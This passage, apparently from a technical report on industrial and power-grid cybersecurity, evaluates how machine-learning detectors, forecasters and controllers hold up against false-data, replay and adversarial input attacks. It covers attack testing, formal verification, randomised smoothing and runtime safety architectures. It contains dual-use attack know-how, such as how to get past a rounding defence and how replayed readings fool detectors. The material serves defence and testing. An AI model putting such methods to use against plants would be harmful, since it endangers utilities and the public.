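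The classifier in the last row withstood the fakes because it compares several sensors with each other and over time. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it on just one sensor, or without the later readings, at least one of the fakes cut its recall to zero. Even the full version failed when they replayed all three of its sensors, although replaying only two left its recall at 0.77.

These results call for some caution because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their descriptions, and could not reproduce the rule-based one's published results on two of its original datasets. The three detectors that failed weren't strong to begin with, and the classifier that did well had an easier task, with three simulated sensors. Still, a person would easily spot the fake readings, so a plant should test a detector with frozen and random readings before buying it, which costs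 almost nothing.

### A good test score is also agreement with the past

Low test error is the usual evidence that a model works. The test records are new to the model, but they normally come from the same plant, years and kinds of event as the training data. A good score therefore shows that the model fits past records, and it predicts future performance only as far as the future resembles those records.

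In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested whether three published intrusion detectors could catch attacks left out of their training data. The detectors, which learn from labelled attacks, were a random forest (a large set of decision trees), a support vector machine and a neural network. The data came from a small gas pipeline rig and contained 35 types of attack in seven categories. In the usual test, which puts every type of attack in both the training and the test data, the random forest caught 97.8% of the records in which an attacker sends the controller false parameters. When Kus and colleagues removed that category from the training data and tested on it again, the random forest caught 2.2%.

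For commands that change the state of the equipment, the neural network's recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. But two of the detectors still caught nearly all attacks that misuse the protocol's function codes, even without training on them. Precision hardly changed in any of these tests, so a utility that tracked only false alarms would not have noticed the drop in recall.

The three detectors also shared some weaknesses. In one attack, the reported pressures were false but mostly within the normal range, and all three detectors were much worse at detecting it when they hadn't been trained on it. They could therefore all have missed the attack, even though they used different methods.

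This result comes from a single dataset, and detectors that train only on normal data wouldn't fail in exactly the same way. But the method is also useful outside intrusion detection. A utility can leave a whole kind of event out of training, such as every ice storm or every loss of a large power station, and then test the forecaster on it. Doing this for seven kinds of event requires training the model seven more times, which takes little compute for most models of this size. The ordinary test score is still useful, because a model that fails on familiar conditions isn't worth testing further.

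### What makes evidence independent

Passing a check is evidence against tampering only if tampering makes a pass less likely. In the three-meter example, the residual test passes 95% of the time whether or not the attacker has added 0.1H, so a pass should not change how strongly an operator suspects this attack. With the trusted meter, the test passes 95% of the time without the attack and 26% of the time with it, so a pass divides the odds of the attack by about 3.6.

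The trusted meter works because the attacker can't alter it along with the others. Owners can get independent evidence in several ways, but they all cost more than another calculation on the data they already have.

#### Protected and separate sensors

The most direct way to detect data that is consistent but false is to add a sensor that the attacker can't reach. The sensor might authenticate its readings or send them out of band, over a route that doesn't pass through the control network. Installing and calibrating it and maintaining a second communication link often cost more than the sensor itself. A water company can guard one tank with a single added gauge, but protecting 300 meters on a large power grid is a major project.

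Separation is easy to lose. If the new gauge reports through the same terminal unit as the old one, an intruder in that unit controls both readings. An engineer may later bring the separate reading into SCADA for convenience and switch off the original link. Encryption and authentication also don't prevent interference with the sensor itself, such as heating a thermometer.

#### Field inspection

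Physical inspection needs no new equipment and can reveal causes that no data check would find, such as a bypass pipe that isn't on the drawings. But it is slow, and can miss short falsifications. A crew that visits each tank at a random time once every 30 days has a 10% chance of arriving during one that lasts three days. Inspection is therefore better suited to problems that develop slowly, or to following up on a suspicious result from another check.

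The inspector has to use a separate instrument, such as a dip tape lowered into the water. A display beside the tank may show the signal from the same transmitter as the control room, in which case it will repeat any calibration error.

#### Physical watermarking

Control systems can also test whether readings are live by disturbing the process slightly and looking for the response. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands, for example by nudging a pump's speed up and down. A recording replayed in place of live readings contains the response to an earlier signal, so it doesn't match the current one.

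In a simple process, let Q be the variance of the ordinary prediction error and U the variance that the watermark adds to the reading. With live data, the prediction accounts for the watermark signal in the reading, so the residual has variance Q. During a replay, the reading contains an old watermark signal but the prediction accounts for the current one, so the variance rises to Q + 2U. Without a watermark, U is zero and the variance is Q in both cases. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) cites earlier results that, under certain stability conditions, a standard detector without a watermark catches replays no more often than it raises false alarms.

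Detection depends heavily on the strength of the watermark. Suppose the watermark's effect on the reading has half the standard deviation of the ordinary error, and the detector pools 100 readings with a 5% false alarm rate. The detector will then catch a replay about 89% of the time. If the operator halves the watermark's strength, that drops to 22%. If the prediction leaves out the watermark, the stronger version increases the standard deviation of the difference between actual and predicted levels by about 12% compared with no watermark. This extra variation may not matter in a large tank but could spoil a precise chemical dose, and the constant small movements also wear the actuators.

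In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) reduce this drawback by adjusting the watermark to the risk. Their program keeps the signal weak in normal operation and strengthens it when the readings look suspicious. They tested it on an emulated Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mechanical system and a real stepper motor, and report rapid detection with a better balance of energy use and control performance than a fixed watermark gave. However, a motor on a bench is very different from a water works, and the method needs tuning for each process. The program also learns its policy from data, so a plant that adopted it would have to inventory another learned component, one that acts directly on the equipment.

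Watermarking has two important gaps. An intruder inside the controller can read the secret signal and fake the response to it. Someone who adds a small offset to live readings does not remove the response to the signal, so a watermark that can detect replayed data may still miss many of the adversarial input changes described earlier.

#### Moving-target defence

Grid operators can defend against hidden changes to the data by using special devices to alter the reactance of their lines. An attacker needs H to work out a hidden change, and H depends on that reactance, so an attack based on the old H should leave a residual. Zografopoulos and colleagues list this approach, called moving-target defence, among the ways to protect a grid.

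The two-line example shows why a small alteration may achieve little. If the operator raises line B's reactance by 11%, its entry in H falls from 2 to 1.8. The attacker, unaware of this, still adds 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 to the readings. The residual is only 0.012, and the attacker could push the estimate almost six times as far before the residual reached the threshold of 0.073. To expose the original attack this way, the operator would have to raise the reactance by about 85%.

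A real grid has many more lines and meters, and altering several well-chosen lines would work better. But any alteration also redirects power, often away from the cheapest arrangement, so customers pay the extra cost for as long as the alteration is in force. The alteration gives no protection against an attack confined to meters whose rows in H stay the same. An attacker who watches the readings for long enough may also learn the new H, so the operator has to keep changing it unpredictably.

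#### Recordings of rare events

Besides testing whether data are true, a utility needs independent evidence that a model will behave well on true but unusual data. The best source is often a recording of a real emergency. Engineers can run a new load forecaster on the readings from a past ice storm and compare its forecasts with the actual load. Unlike a simulation, the recording includes the broken sensors, late data and odd decisions made that day.

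Such recordings are scarce. If a model handles three storms correctly and they are typical of future ones, its failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If it handles 20 correctly, the upper limit falls to 14%. Utilities in the same region could pool their recordings to get closer to 20, though each would first have to convert the others' data to its own sensors and network.

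The storms must also have been absent from the model's training data, which a vendor may be unable or unwilling to confirm. A recording can't show the effects of actions the operators didn't take. If a model that controls batteries would have discharged them an hour earlier than the operators did, the later readings no longer apply, and engineers need a simulator to work out what would have happened.

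## Testing and proving robustness

A vendor who calls a model robust may mean that testers searched for a harmful change to the inputs and didn't find one, though a better search could still find one later. The vendor may instead mean that no change within S, the set of changes the attacker could make, can succeed. This second claim requires a mathematical proof, which also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay within S.

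Technical papers don't always make clear which claim they support. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), the step called "verification" samples operating points and counts those where the neural network's stability condition holds but the grid is unstable. The network passes if the count is zero. With 10,000 random samples, a zero count gives 95% confidence that no more than about 0.03% of similar points fail. This is useful evidence about ordinary operation, but the estimate doesn't apply to points chosen by an attacker, since those aren't random.

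### How to run an attack test

Testers should write down S before the search begins, including the instruments and data checks they assume are working, because it is tempting to dismiss a damaging change as unrealistic after finding it.

The attack then has to suit the defence. Take the pump detector whose score of 0.72 fell to 0.62 when an attacker moved each of its 100 inputs by 0.02. Suppose the vendor now rounds every input to the nearest 0.05. Rounding usually removes a tiny change to an input, so the gradient is zero and a gradient search never leaves its starting point. The vendor reports that the attack failed. But an attacker can calculate the gradient without the rounding and apply the same changes of 0.02. These changes push about 40 of the 100 inputs over a rounding boundary, and each of those inputs moves by 0.05. The score falls by about 40 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.1, as before, and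 the crew still gets no alarm.

Many published defences have failed for similar reasons. A standard attack may fail because the defence disrupts its search for harmful changes, but those changes still exist, and an attacker who adapts can find them. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cites two well-known papers on this problem: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods*. The choice of attacker matters just as much for plant detectors, as the wide range of results in Pasikhani and colleagues' experiment showed.

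Simple checks can expose a broken search. A gradient search should do more harm than random noise of the same size. Enlarging S should never reduce the worst damage, and an attacker who can replace all the readings should nearly always succeed. If a result fails any of these checks, the testers need to repair the attack before reporting that the model resisted it.

Testers also need enough random restarts. They can check this by recording the worst result after 10, 100 and 1,000 restarts. If it is still getting worse between 100 and 1,000, they haven't searched enough.

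The report should give the worst result for each operating condition, since an average would hide the conditions under which the model fails. Here is how it might look for an invented leak detector, with a leak of 0.5 m³ per minute:

| Operating condition | Usual time to alarm | Longest time found under attack | Water lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, low demand | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 30,000 litres |
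| Morning peak | 1 hour | 5 hours | 150,000 litres |
| Night, backup gauge away for repair | 20 minutes | No alarm in 24 hours | At least 720,000 litres |

Only the last column gives a manager something to act on. It would show megawatts of missing generation for a load forecaster and the number of missed alarms for an intrusion detector.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, built the physical consequence into the search itself. In dangerous fire weather, a utility may switch off power lines so that they can't start fires. Calculating the best choice of lines took more than 15 hours on a test grid with 118 nodes (substations or similar connection points), so the researchers trained neural networks to predict it. Their attacker picks the loads and fire risks, keeping each load within 25% of normal.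 A simulated operator then adjusts the generators to keep as much load connected as possible. The search looks for

max over loads and risks of [ min over generator settings of load lost ]

so it ignores mistakes that an operator could easily correct.

Chevalier and colleagues trained 12 networks for three grids, and for each one the search found a larger loss than 100 random samples did. On the 24-node grid, the loss was 2.6 to 3.6 times as large. Each search took 1 to 31 seconds. In one example from the 14-node grid, the search raised most of the active power loads and lowered most of the reactive ones (reactive power sustains voltages but does no useful work). The researchers call this counterintuitive because high reactive load usually goes with lost load. A tester choosing cases by hand might never have tried it.

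Each network gives every line a probability, and a utility would switch off the lines below 0.5. This rounding has no useful gradient, so the researchers ran the search on the unrounded probabilities and then recalculated the loss with the rounded ones. For the smallest network on the 118-node grid, recalculating raised the loss from 10.45 to 28.18 in the paper's units, so testers who skipped this step would have missed most of the harm.

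Even these results are only lower bounds on the worst case. On the 118-node grid, the researchers discarded random samples in which so many lines switched off that the solver found no solution. They attribute this to how they modelled the grid, but a utility should examine such cases before discarding them, because they could include the worst ones.

### How a proof works

A proof has to cover every change in S at once. Consider a detector with only two inputs, which an attacker can change by d₁ and d₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Near the current readings, its formulas are

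a = max(0, 0.05 + d₁ + d₂)

b = max(0, 0.05 + d₁ − d₂)

score = 0.8 − a − b

The function max(0, z), or ReLU, is the most common nonlinear step in neural networks. With no attack, the score is 0.7. The detector raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.4, so we need to check whether the attacker can push it below 0.4.

Bound propagation follows the range of possible values through the network. In its simplest form, it computes a maximum of 0.25 for both a and b, so the score can't fall below 0.3. This bound is correct but inconclusive. It is loose because the method allows d₂ to be 0.1 in one formula and −0.1 in the other at the same time.

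Better tools keep track of the inputs by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. When z lies between −0.15 and 0.25, as it does in both formulas, max(0, z) is never above 0.625 × (z + 0.15). Adding the two upper lines gives

a + b ≤ 0.625 × (0.4 + 2d₁) ≤ 0.375

because d₂ cancels out. The score is therefore at least 0.425, which proves that the alarm will sound.

Mixed-integer verification finds the exact minimum. For each ReLU it adds a variable r that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If z lies between L and U, the conditions are

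a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ U × r, a ≤ z − L × (1 − r)

When r is 1, the constraints force a to equal z, and when r is 0, they force a to be zero. Once every r is fixed, the network is linear and an ordinary optimisation program can find its lowest score. In the example, the lowest score is 0.5 with both units on, 0.6 with only one on, and 0.8 with both off, so the true worst case is 0.5.

The number of combinations doubles with each unit, so 50 units have about 10¹⁵. Branch and bound splits the problem step by step and discards any group of combinations whose bound is already safe. This often works well, although *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that in the worst case the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with network size. A widely used program, α,β-CROWN, starts with straight-line bounds, adjusts their slopes and then branches where necessary. *Bridging Control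 with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using it for control problems. Such a program returns a proof, a harmful input or, if time runs out, "unknown", which doesn't mean that the model is vulnerable.

### What researchers have proved about power-system models

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, describe their framework as the first for verifying neural networks in power systems. Their networks classify operating points as safe or unsafe, mostly according to whether the grid would survive the loss of a line. The network for a 9-node grid had 150 ReLU units, and one for a 162-node grid had 400. Training the networks so that 80% of the weights were zero made them much easier to verify. On the 9-node grid, the average time to find how far a point could move without changing class fell from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds. On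 the 162-node grid, the solver had no answer for the full network after 50 minutes but took 22 seconds for the sparse one.

The proofs were also fairly tight. On the 162-node grid, conventional calculation shows that every point is unsafe until at least one generator reaches 66.2% of its range. The reduced network provably classifies every point as unsafe up to 65.2%.

Later work turned to optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) obtained guarantees on grids of up to 300 nodes. Their proved bounds were up to ten times larger than the worst errors that conventional methods found. They also found that the worst errors occur at the edges of the training data's range, and that training on a wider range than the model will need reduces these errors.

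In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) studied grids of up to 793 nodes using the full nonlinear grid equations. Their guarantees cover every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. They trained some networks normally and others with a penalty on the proved worst case. For each grid limit, they then searched for the smallest violation that the verifier could prove was never exceeded. Each search ran for at most 100 or 300 seconds, depending on the grid. The table gives the results for networks that predict every voltage on the 793-node grid. In the last row, one unit is the nominal voltage. In the other rows, it is usually 100 MW or the reactive equivalent.

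| Limit | Normal training: worst in 5,000 tests | Normal training: proved maximum | With penalty: worst in 5,000 tests | With penalty: proved maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 3,559 | 0.54 | 6.72 |
| Voltage | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A bound that allows the voltage to exceed its limit by 53 times the nominal value is plainly loose, and it does not predict what the model will do. The penalty makes the bounds far more informative, but the true worst error in active power could still be anywhere from 76 to 466 MW. An attack search could narrow this range by raising the lower figure.

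The paper describes all the operating limits as verified, but for most of them the researchers proved only how large a violation could be. They did rule out line overloads on the 57-node grid. They concede that a maximum voltage violation of 0.35 may be too high for widespread use, while a generator setting outside its limits is easy to cut back.

The newest results concern graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring nodes along the lines of the grid. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) checks whether predicted voltages stay within limits when the power at each node changes by up to 1%. In a three-layer network, each prediction depends only on nodes up to three lines away, typically 15 to 35 of the 118 on the largest grid, so the verifier can ignore the rest. For networks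 that calculate power flows, the verifier proved 99.3% of outputs safe on a 24-node grid under the smallest changes, but only 71.7% on a 39-node grid under changes of 1%. For networks that calculate optimal power flow, it proved nearly all outputs safe. Verification took between 0.2 and 84 seconds per case.

A verification result can depend on the tool as well as the model. Tumlin and colleagues also verified a network that predicts whether a fault will cause a cascading failure. Their program proved that small changes couldn't alter the network's answer in 99 of 100 cases. An earlier program, CORA, proved this in 86 cases for the same network and changes, but was about ten times faster. A tester could therefore run CORA first and use the slower program on the remaining 14 cases.

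### Randomised smoothing

These tools have to work through the structure of the network, which becomes hard when it is very large. Randomised smoothing treats the model as a closed box. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) attributes the method to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter and gives their result. For a yes-or-no classifier, no change smaller than

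R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a straight boundary separates "alarm" from "no alarm". If the boundary lies at distance R from the input, the noisy input stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(R/s), and solving for R gives the formula. No other boundary with the same p allows a smaller change to reverse the vote.

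With s = 0.1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. An attacker who changes a single sensor would have to shift its reading by at least 0.23 of its usual spread. If the attacker changes 100 sensors equally, the minimum falls to 0.23/√100, or about 0.023, on each. For a temperature with a usual spread of 10 °C, that is about 0.23 °C.

The pump detector with a score of 0.72 has a much smaller guarantee. Noise of 0.1 on each input spreads its score by 0.05, so about 66% of the noisy copies stay above the threshold of 0.7. This gives R = 0.04, or 0.004 per sensor. The earlier attack used changes five times as large.

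The exact value of p is unknown, so testers estimate it from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, testers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which makes R about 0.25. Doubling R with the same noise and confidence would take more than 16 million copies, all giving the same answer.

More noise also increases R, but *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) points out that the noise can hide the fault the detector is meant to find. A slight vibration from a worn bearing would be among the first signals lost. The same paper finds that R depends heavily on the alarm threshold and proposes measuring performance over many thresholds. A buyer should therefore ask for R at the threshold the plant will use, and for the detector's recall after smoothing. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) extends the method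 to models that forecast a range of possible values. Such forecasts suit load and wind better than a yes-or-no answer.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training tries to make the model itself harder to fool. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low average loss on the records. Adversarial training minimises

average over records of [ max over d in S of L(f_w(x + d), y) ]

In adversarial training, the program attacks the current model at each step and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered inputs. Heinrich and colleagues explain that the program must generate new attacks at every step because the most damaging input changes depend on the current weights. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly ten times as long. The model becomes more robust to the type of attack it trained on, but there is no proof that it is robust to other types.

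Making a model more robust often makes it somewhat less accurate on clean data. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, chose their training attacks to balance robustness and accuracy. In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023), adversarial training cut the error under attack by more than half and raised the average percentage error on clean data by 1%.

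That 1% could be a relative increase or an increase of one percentage point. For the invented forecaster in the inventory, which has an average error of 2.1%, a relative increase of 1% would hardly be measurable. An increase of one percentage point would raise the error to 3.1%, adding 150 MW in an average hour on a 15,000 MW system, even on days without an attack. Suppose attacks would add ten points to the error and the training removes five of them. Judged by average error alone, the training is then worthwhile only if attacks occur on more than one day in six. A utility might still want it if attacks are rarer, because one very large error can cost more than many small ones.

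The penalty that Giraud and colleagues used is a related method, and it also had drawbacks. For the 793-node network in the table, the average match between predicted and actual active load at each node fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. The match for the whole system fell from 99.2% to 98.7%, which put the imbalance above the 1% that the researchers treat as acceptable. Training took 42% longer. On the 57-node grid, the penalty hardly affected accuracy.

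Training on adversarial examples can also improve accuracy. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 adversarial examples to the 8,500 training records for the 9-node grid, accuracy on new data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. Unlike standard adversarial training, their method used conventional calculations to find the true class of each altered point. This matters because near the limit of safe operation, a small change in generation can make a safe grid unsafe, and the model should then change its answer. The method gave the model more correctly labelled examples close to this boundary, where it had been weakest. The calculations were easy for a grid with four inputs but would take much longer for a large one.

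### From a certificate to safety

A vendor can use a valid proof to conclude that attacks on a utility's model can't cause harm only if S includes everything the attacker can do, the proved property rules out the harm, and the utility is running the same model that the proof covers.

#### The set S matches the attacker

Including too many changes in S makes a proof harder to obtain but doesn't invalidate it. If S leaves out a change that the attacker can make, the proof doesn't apply to that attack. The guarantee of Giraud and colleagues stops at 100% of nominal load, so it doesn't cover a heatwave that pushes demand to 105%. A smoothing radius of 0.23 doesn't cover an intruder who shifts the readings of several meters by a large but consistent amount.

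A proof can also cover a smaller set of input changes than it appears to. Tumlin and colleagues define their property for independent changes at every node. But as they describe the construction, a single number scales the change in a given quantity, such as active power, at all the nodes together. If the software works this way, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who aligns small changes by raising the active power reading at one node and lowering it at the next. The proof also assumes a fixed grid diagram, so the utility would need a new one after a line outage.

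Many proofs apply only to changes around particular readings, so a certificate for 100 stored cases doesn't automatically cover new readings. The owner must either get a proof for the whole operating range or run the verifier on each new input. The verifier takes up to 84 seconds per case, which is fast enough for an hourly study but too slow for a relay.

Making S more realistic can improve a proof. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis asked how much wind power the 9-node grid could take before their full neural network would classify every operating point as unsafe. The correct answer was 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity. They first got 97.4%, because the solver used impossible points with almost no load to absorb the wind. After they required generation to match load, they got 90.3%.

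#### The property matches the harm

Robustness often means only that an answer won't change, and that answer may be wrong. The cascading-failure network that Tumlin and colleagues verified was correct about 81% of the time, yet they could prove that its answer was stable in 99% of cases. If those cases are typical, most of the network's wrong answers are provably stable too. Their voltage property has a similar gap, since a predicted voltage can stay within limits while the real one doesn't.

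Giraud and colleagues' results show that a proof can leave out the quantity that causes harm. One of their networks predicts generator settings, and a conventional program then calculates the flows on the lines. The verifier can't analyze that program, so its proofs don't cover the flows. For the 118-node grid, they proved that the network trained with the penalty never breaks the voltage limits at the generators, but its settings still overloaded some lines in ordinary tests.

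Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, apply a neural network repeatedly to estimate the state of a grid after a line fails, and they certify conditions under which the repetition settles on an answer. This is valuable for a calculation that has to finish, but it doesn't guarantee robustness against false inputs.

A more useful property would limit the difference between the model's answer and the true physical result for every input in S. This is harder to verify because the verifier also needs equations for the physical process, which have errors of their own. When a model's output goes through other software, testers can at least trace how the worst inputs they find affect the breakers or pumps, as Chevalier and colleagues did.

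#### The deployed model is the verified one

Researchers usually train a network in one program and export its weights to another for verification. A plant may then run a third version, compressed to fit a small controller. If the compressed version stores weights between −1 and 1 in 256 steps, a weight of 0.05 becomes about 0.047. Small differences like this across many weights can add up and push a score to the wrong side of a threshold that it cleared narrowly in the proof. Even without compression, computers round their results, while many proofs assume exact arithmetic.

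A robustness proof has to cover the input scaling and the alarm threshold as well as the model's weights, because all three are part of the learned component. The certificate should therefore include the hashes of the files that contain them, and engineers can run the verified and installed versions on the same few thousand inputs to look for differences. Retraining produces new weights, so the old certificate no longer applies.

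The verifier is software and can be wrong. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests verifiers on problems whose correct answers are known, and cites an earlier paper, *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. An attack test on the installed system is a good check on the proof, because finding a single harmful change within S would show a fault in the verifier, the export or the installation.

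## Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

A learned component doesn't have to be robust if its wrong outputs can't do serious harm. Engineers already expect a pump to jam or an operator to press the wrong button now and then, so they add a relief valve or an interlock to limit the damage. Doing the same for a neural network avoids much of the difficulty of proving it robust, because a level switch and a few lines of PLC code are far easier to test than a million weights.

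The argument depends on conditions that many plants meet only partly. The harm has to come from an action that a device can block, and the device needs readings that the attacker hasn't corrupted. The plant also needs a safe state and enough time to reach it.

### Output and rate limits

The simplest protection is a check between the model and the equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) reports advice from Michael Hoffman, who wrote a survey report for the SANS Institute, a cyber security training organisation. He recommends checks that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

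Suppose a model sets the pressure in a water main that normally runs at 4 to 5 bar and can take 6. If the model outputs 9 bar, the PLC rejects that value and keeps the last one it accepted. Reducing the value to 6 bar would be worse, because the main would stay at its limit for as long as the fault lasted. The PLC accepts an output of 6 bar but limits the rise to 0.1 bar per minute, so going from 4 to 6 bar takes 20 minutes. This prevents a pressure surge and gives operators time to respond to the flag.

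The limits should run in the PLC or another device that the model's server can't alter. The owner also has to know whether the model can send commands. In the SANS survey, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and another 26% of respondents weren't sure. Such a system often combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents what the combination can do.

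### The Simplex architecture

Fixed limits do not account for the condition of the plant. Switching off a pump is harmless when a tank is half full but can flood the site when the tank is nearly full. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers developed the Simplex architecture for such cases in the 1990s, originally for process control. It consists of a high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and brakes.

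*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a design that separates capability from authority. The learned controller can output any command, but its commands reach the plant only while a decision module allows them. Otherwise, a simple controller takes over, which can be slow and inefficient as long as it keeps the plant safe.

Deciding when to switch to the simple controller is hard. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no limit, from recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 50 km/h is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. Engineers therefore set the switch to happen before the plant reaches the edge of the recoverable states, with a margin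 based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

### When a pump controller must hand over

The tank in the earlier example has a floor area of 100 m² and a pump that removes 3 m³ per minute. A learned controller now runs the pump and delays pumping until electricity is cheap. Inflow never exceeds 2.5 m³ per minute, so the level rises by at most 25 mm a minute with the pump off and falls by at least 5 mm a minute with it on. The tank overflows at 3,700 mm. A separate safety system closes the inlet at 3,600 mm, which disrupts the works upstream. The simple controller's only rule is to start the pump and keep it running, and it has to do this before the level reaches 3,600 mm to avoid that disruption.

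| Allowance | Calculation | Level after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| None (the inlet closes) | | 3,600 mm |
| The pump takes 5 minutes to start and deliver its full flow | 5 × 25 = 125 mm | 3,475 mm |
| The decision module checks the level once a minute | 1 × 25 = 25 mm | 3,450 mm |
| The gauge may read 10 mm low | 10 mm | 3,440 mm |

The highest recoverable level is 3,475 mm, and the simple controller has to take over when the gauge reads 3,440 mm. If the company instead switched at its existing high-level alarm of 3,500 mm, the inlet could close more than two minutes before the pump reached full flow.

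If an operator had to start the pump and needed 15 minutes to notice the alarm, check the screen and act, the handover level would have to be another 375 mm lower, at 3,065 mm. The learned controller would then have 37.5 m³ less storage to use while waiting for cheaper electricity.

The company also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, once the simple controller takes over, it stays in charge for good. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that switches back once the system is safe and stable. If control returned as soon as the gauge fell below 3,440 mm, the learned controller could stop the pump immediately, and the two controllers might start and stop it every few minutes. With a return level of 3,000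 mm, the pump would run for about two hours at the highest inflow. Phan and colleagues also retrain the learned controller while the system is running, which in a plant would mean changing its weights without an approved release.

All these figures depend on the maximum inflow. If a storm brought 3.5 m³ per minute, the pump couldn't keep up, and no handover level would prevent the inlet from closing. Some systems have no simple action that is always safe. In Tackett and colleagues' simulated grid, for example, disconnecting a load could stop an attack or make it worse.

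### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely, even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter instead looks for the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

minimise (u − u₀)², where the plant must stay in a recoverable state after action u

Here u₀ is the proposed action. Suppose the tank has a variable-speed pump that is already running and responds at once, and the filter must keep the level at or below 3,580 mm. The level is 3,570 mm, and the learned controller proposes pumping 1 m³ per minute. At the highest inflow, the level would reach 3,585 mm a minute later. The filter raises the pumping rate to 1.5 m³ per minute, which limits the level to 3,580 mm. A Simplex switch would have run the pump at its full 3 m³ per minute.

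*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three filters that rely on a backup controller. It compares the states in which each filter leaves the learned controller's proposed action unchanged. This matters to an owner because unnecessary corrections reduce the benefit of using a learned controller.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the backup controller doesn't need to be proven safe in advance if the system checks its commands during operation. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. This strongly supports the idea that a system can be safe with an unreliable model inside it, at least where engineers can predict the motion well and trust the measurements.

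Keeping a system within limits may not be enough. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds guarantees that the system also stabilizes, and demonstrates them in a driver-assistance scenario. The filter can correct commands from either a person or a learned controller.

### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system has its own sensor, logic and actuator, and acts only when the process reaches a dangerous condition. A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve does this job in the tank. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A function that rarely has to act may fail at most one time in 10 when needed at SIL 1, and at most one time in 100 at SIL 2.

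Adding a learned controller can make an unchanged safety system inadequate. Suppose the float switch and valve fail once in 100 demands. If the old controller let the level reach 3,600 mm once in ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 1,000 years. If the learned controller lets this happen once a year, the tank would overflow about once in 100 years. The company therefore has to redo the safety study.

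This multiplication also assumes that the controller and the safety system fail independently. An intruder who can reach both can make them fail together. The third edition of IEC 61508-2, which covers hardware, adds requirements on common cause failures, according to IEC (2026).

### Where these protections fail

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies the basic problem of safety-critical control, which is that actions that seem to break no limit now can lead to states where failure is unavoidable. Simplex and safety filters guard against this only for the dangers their designers have modelled. They would still let the learned controller start and stop the pump every minute at 2,000 mm until the motor overheated. The model that sets the water pressure could swing the main between 4 and 6 bar 36 times a day without exceeding its rate limit, and slowly fatigue the pipes. Caps on pump starts and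 pressure cycles would prevent these two failures, but an engineer has to think of each case. Limits on single devices also miss combined effects. If 500 pumps of 200 kW start in the same minute, the grid has to supply another 100 MW, even though every pump is within its own limits.

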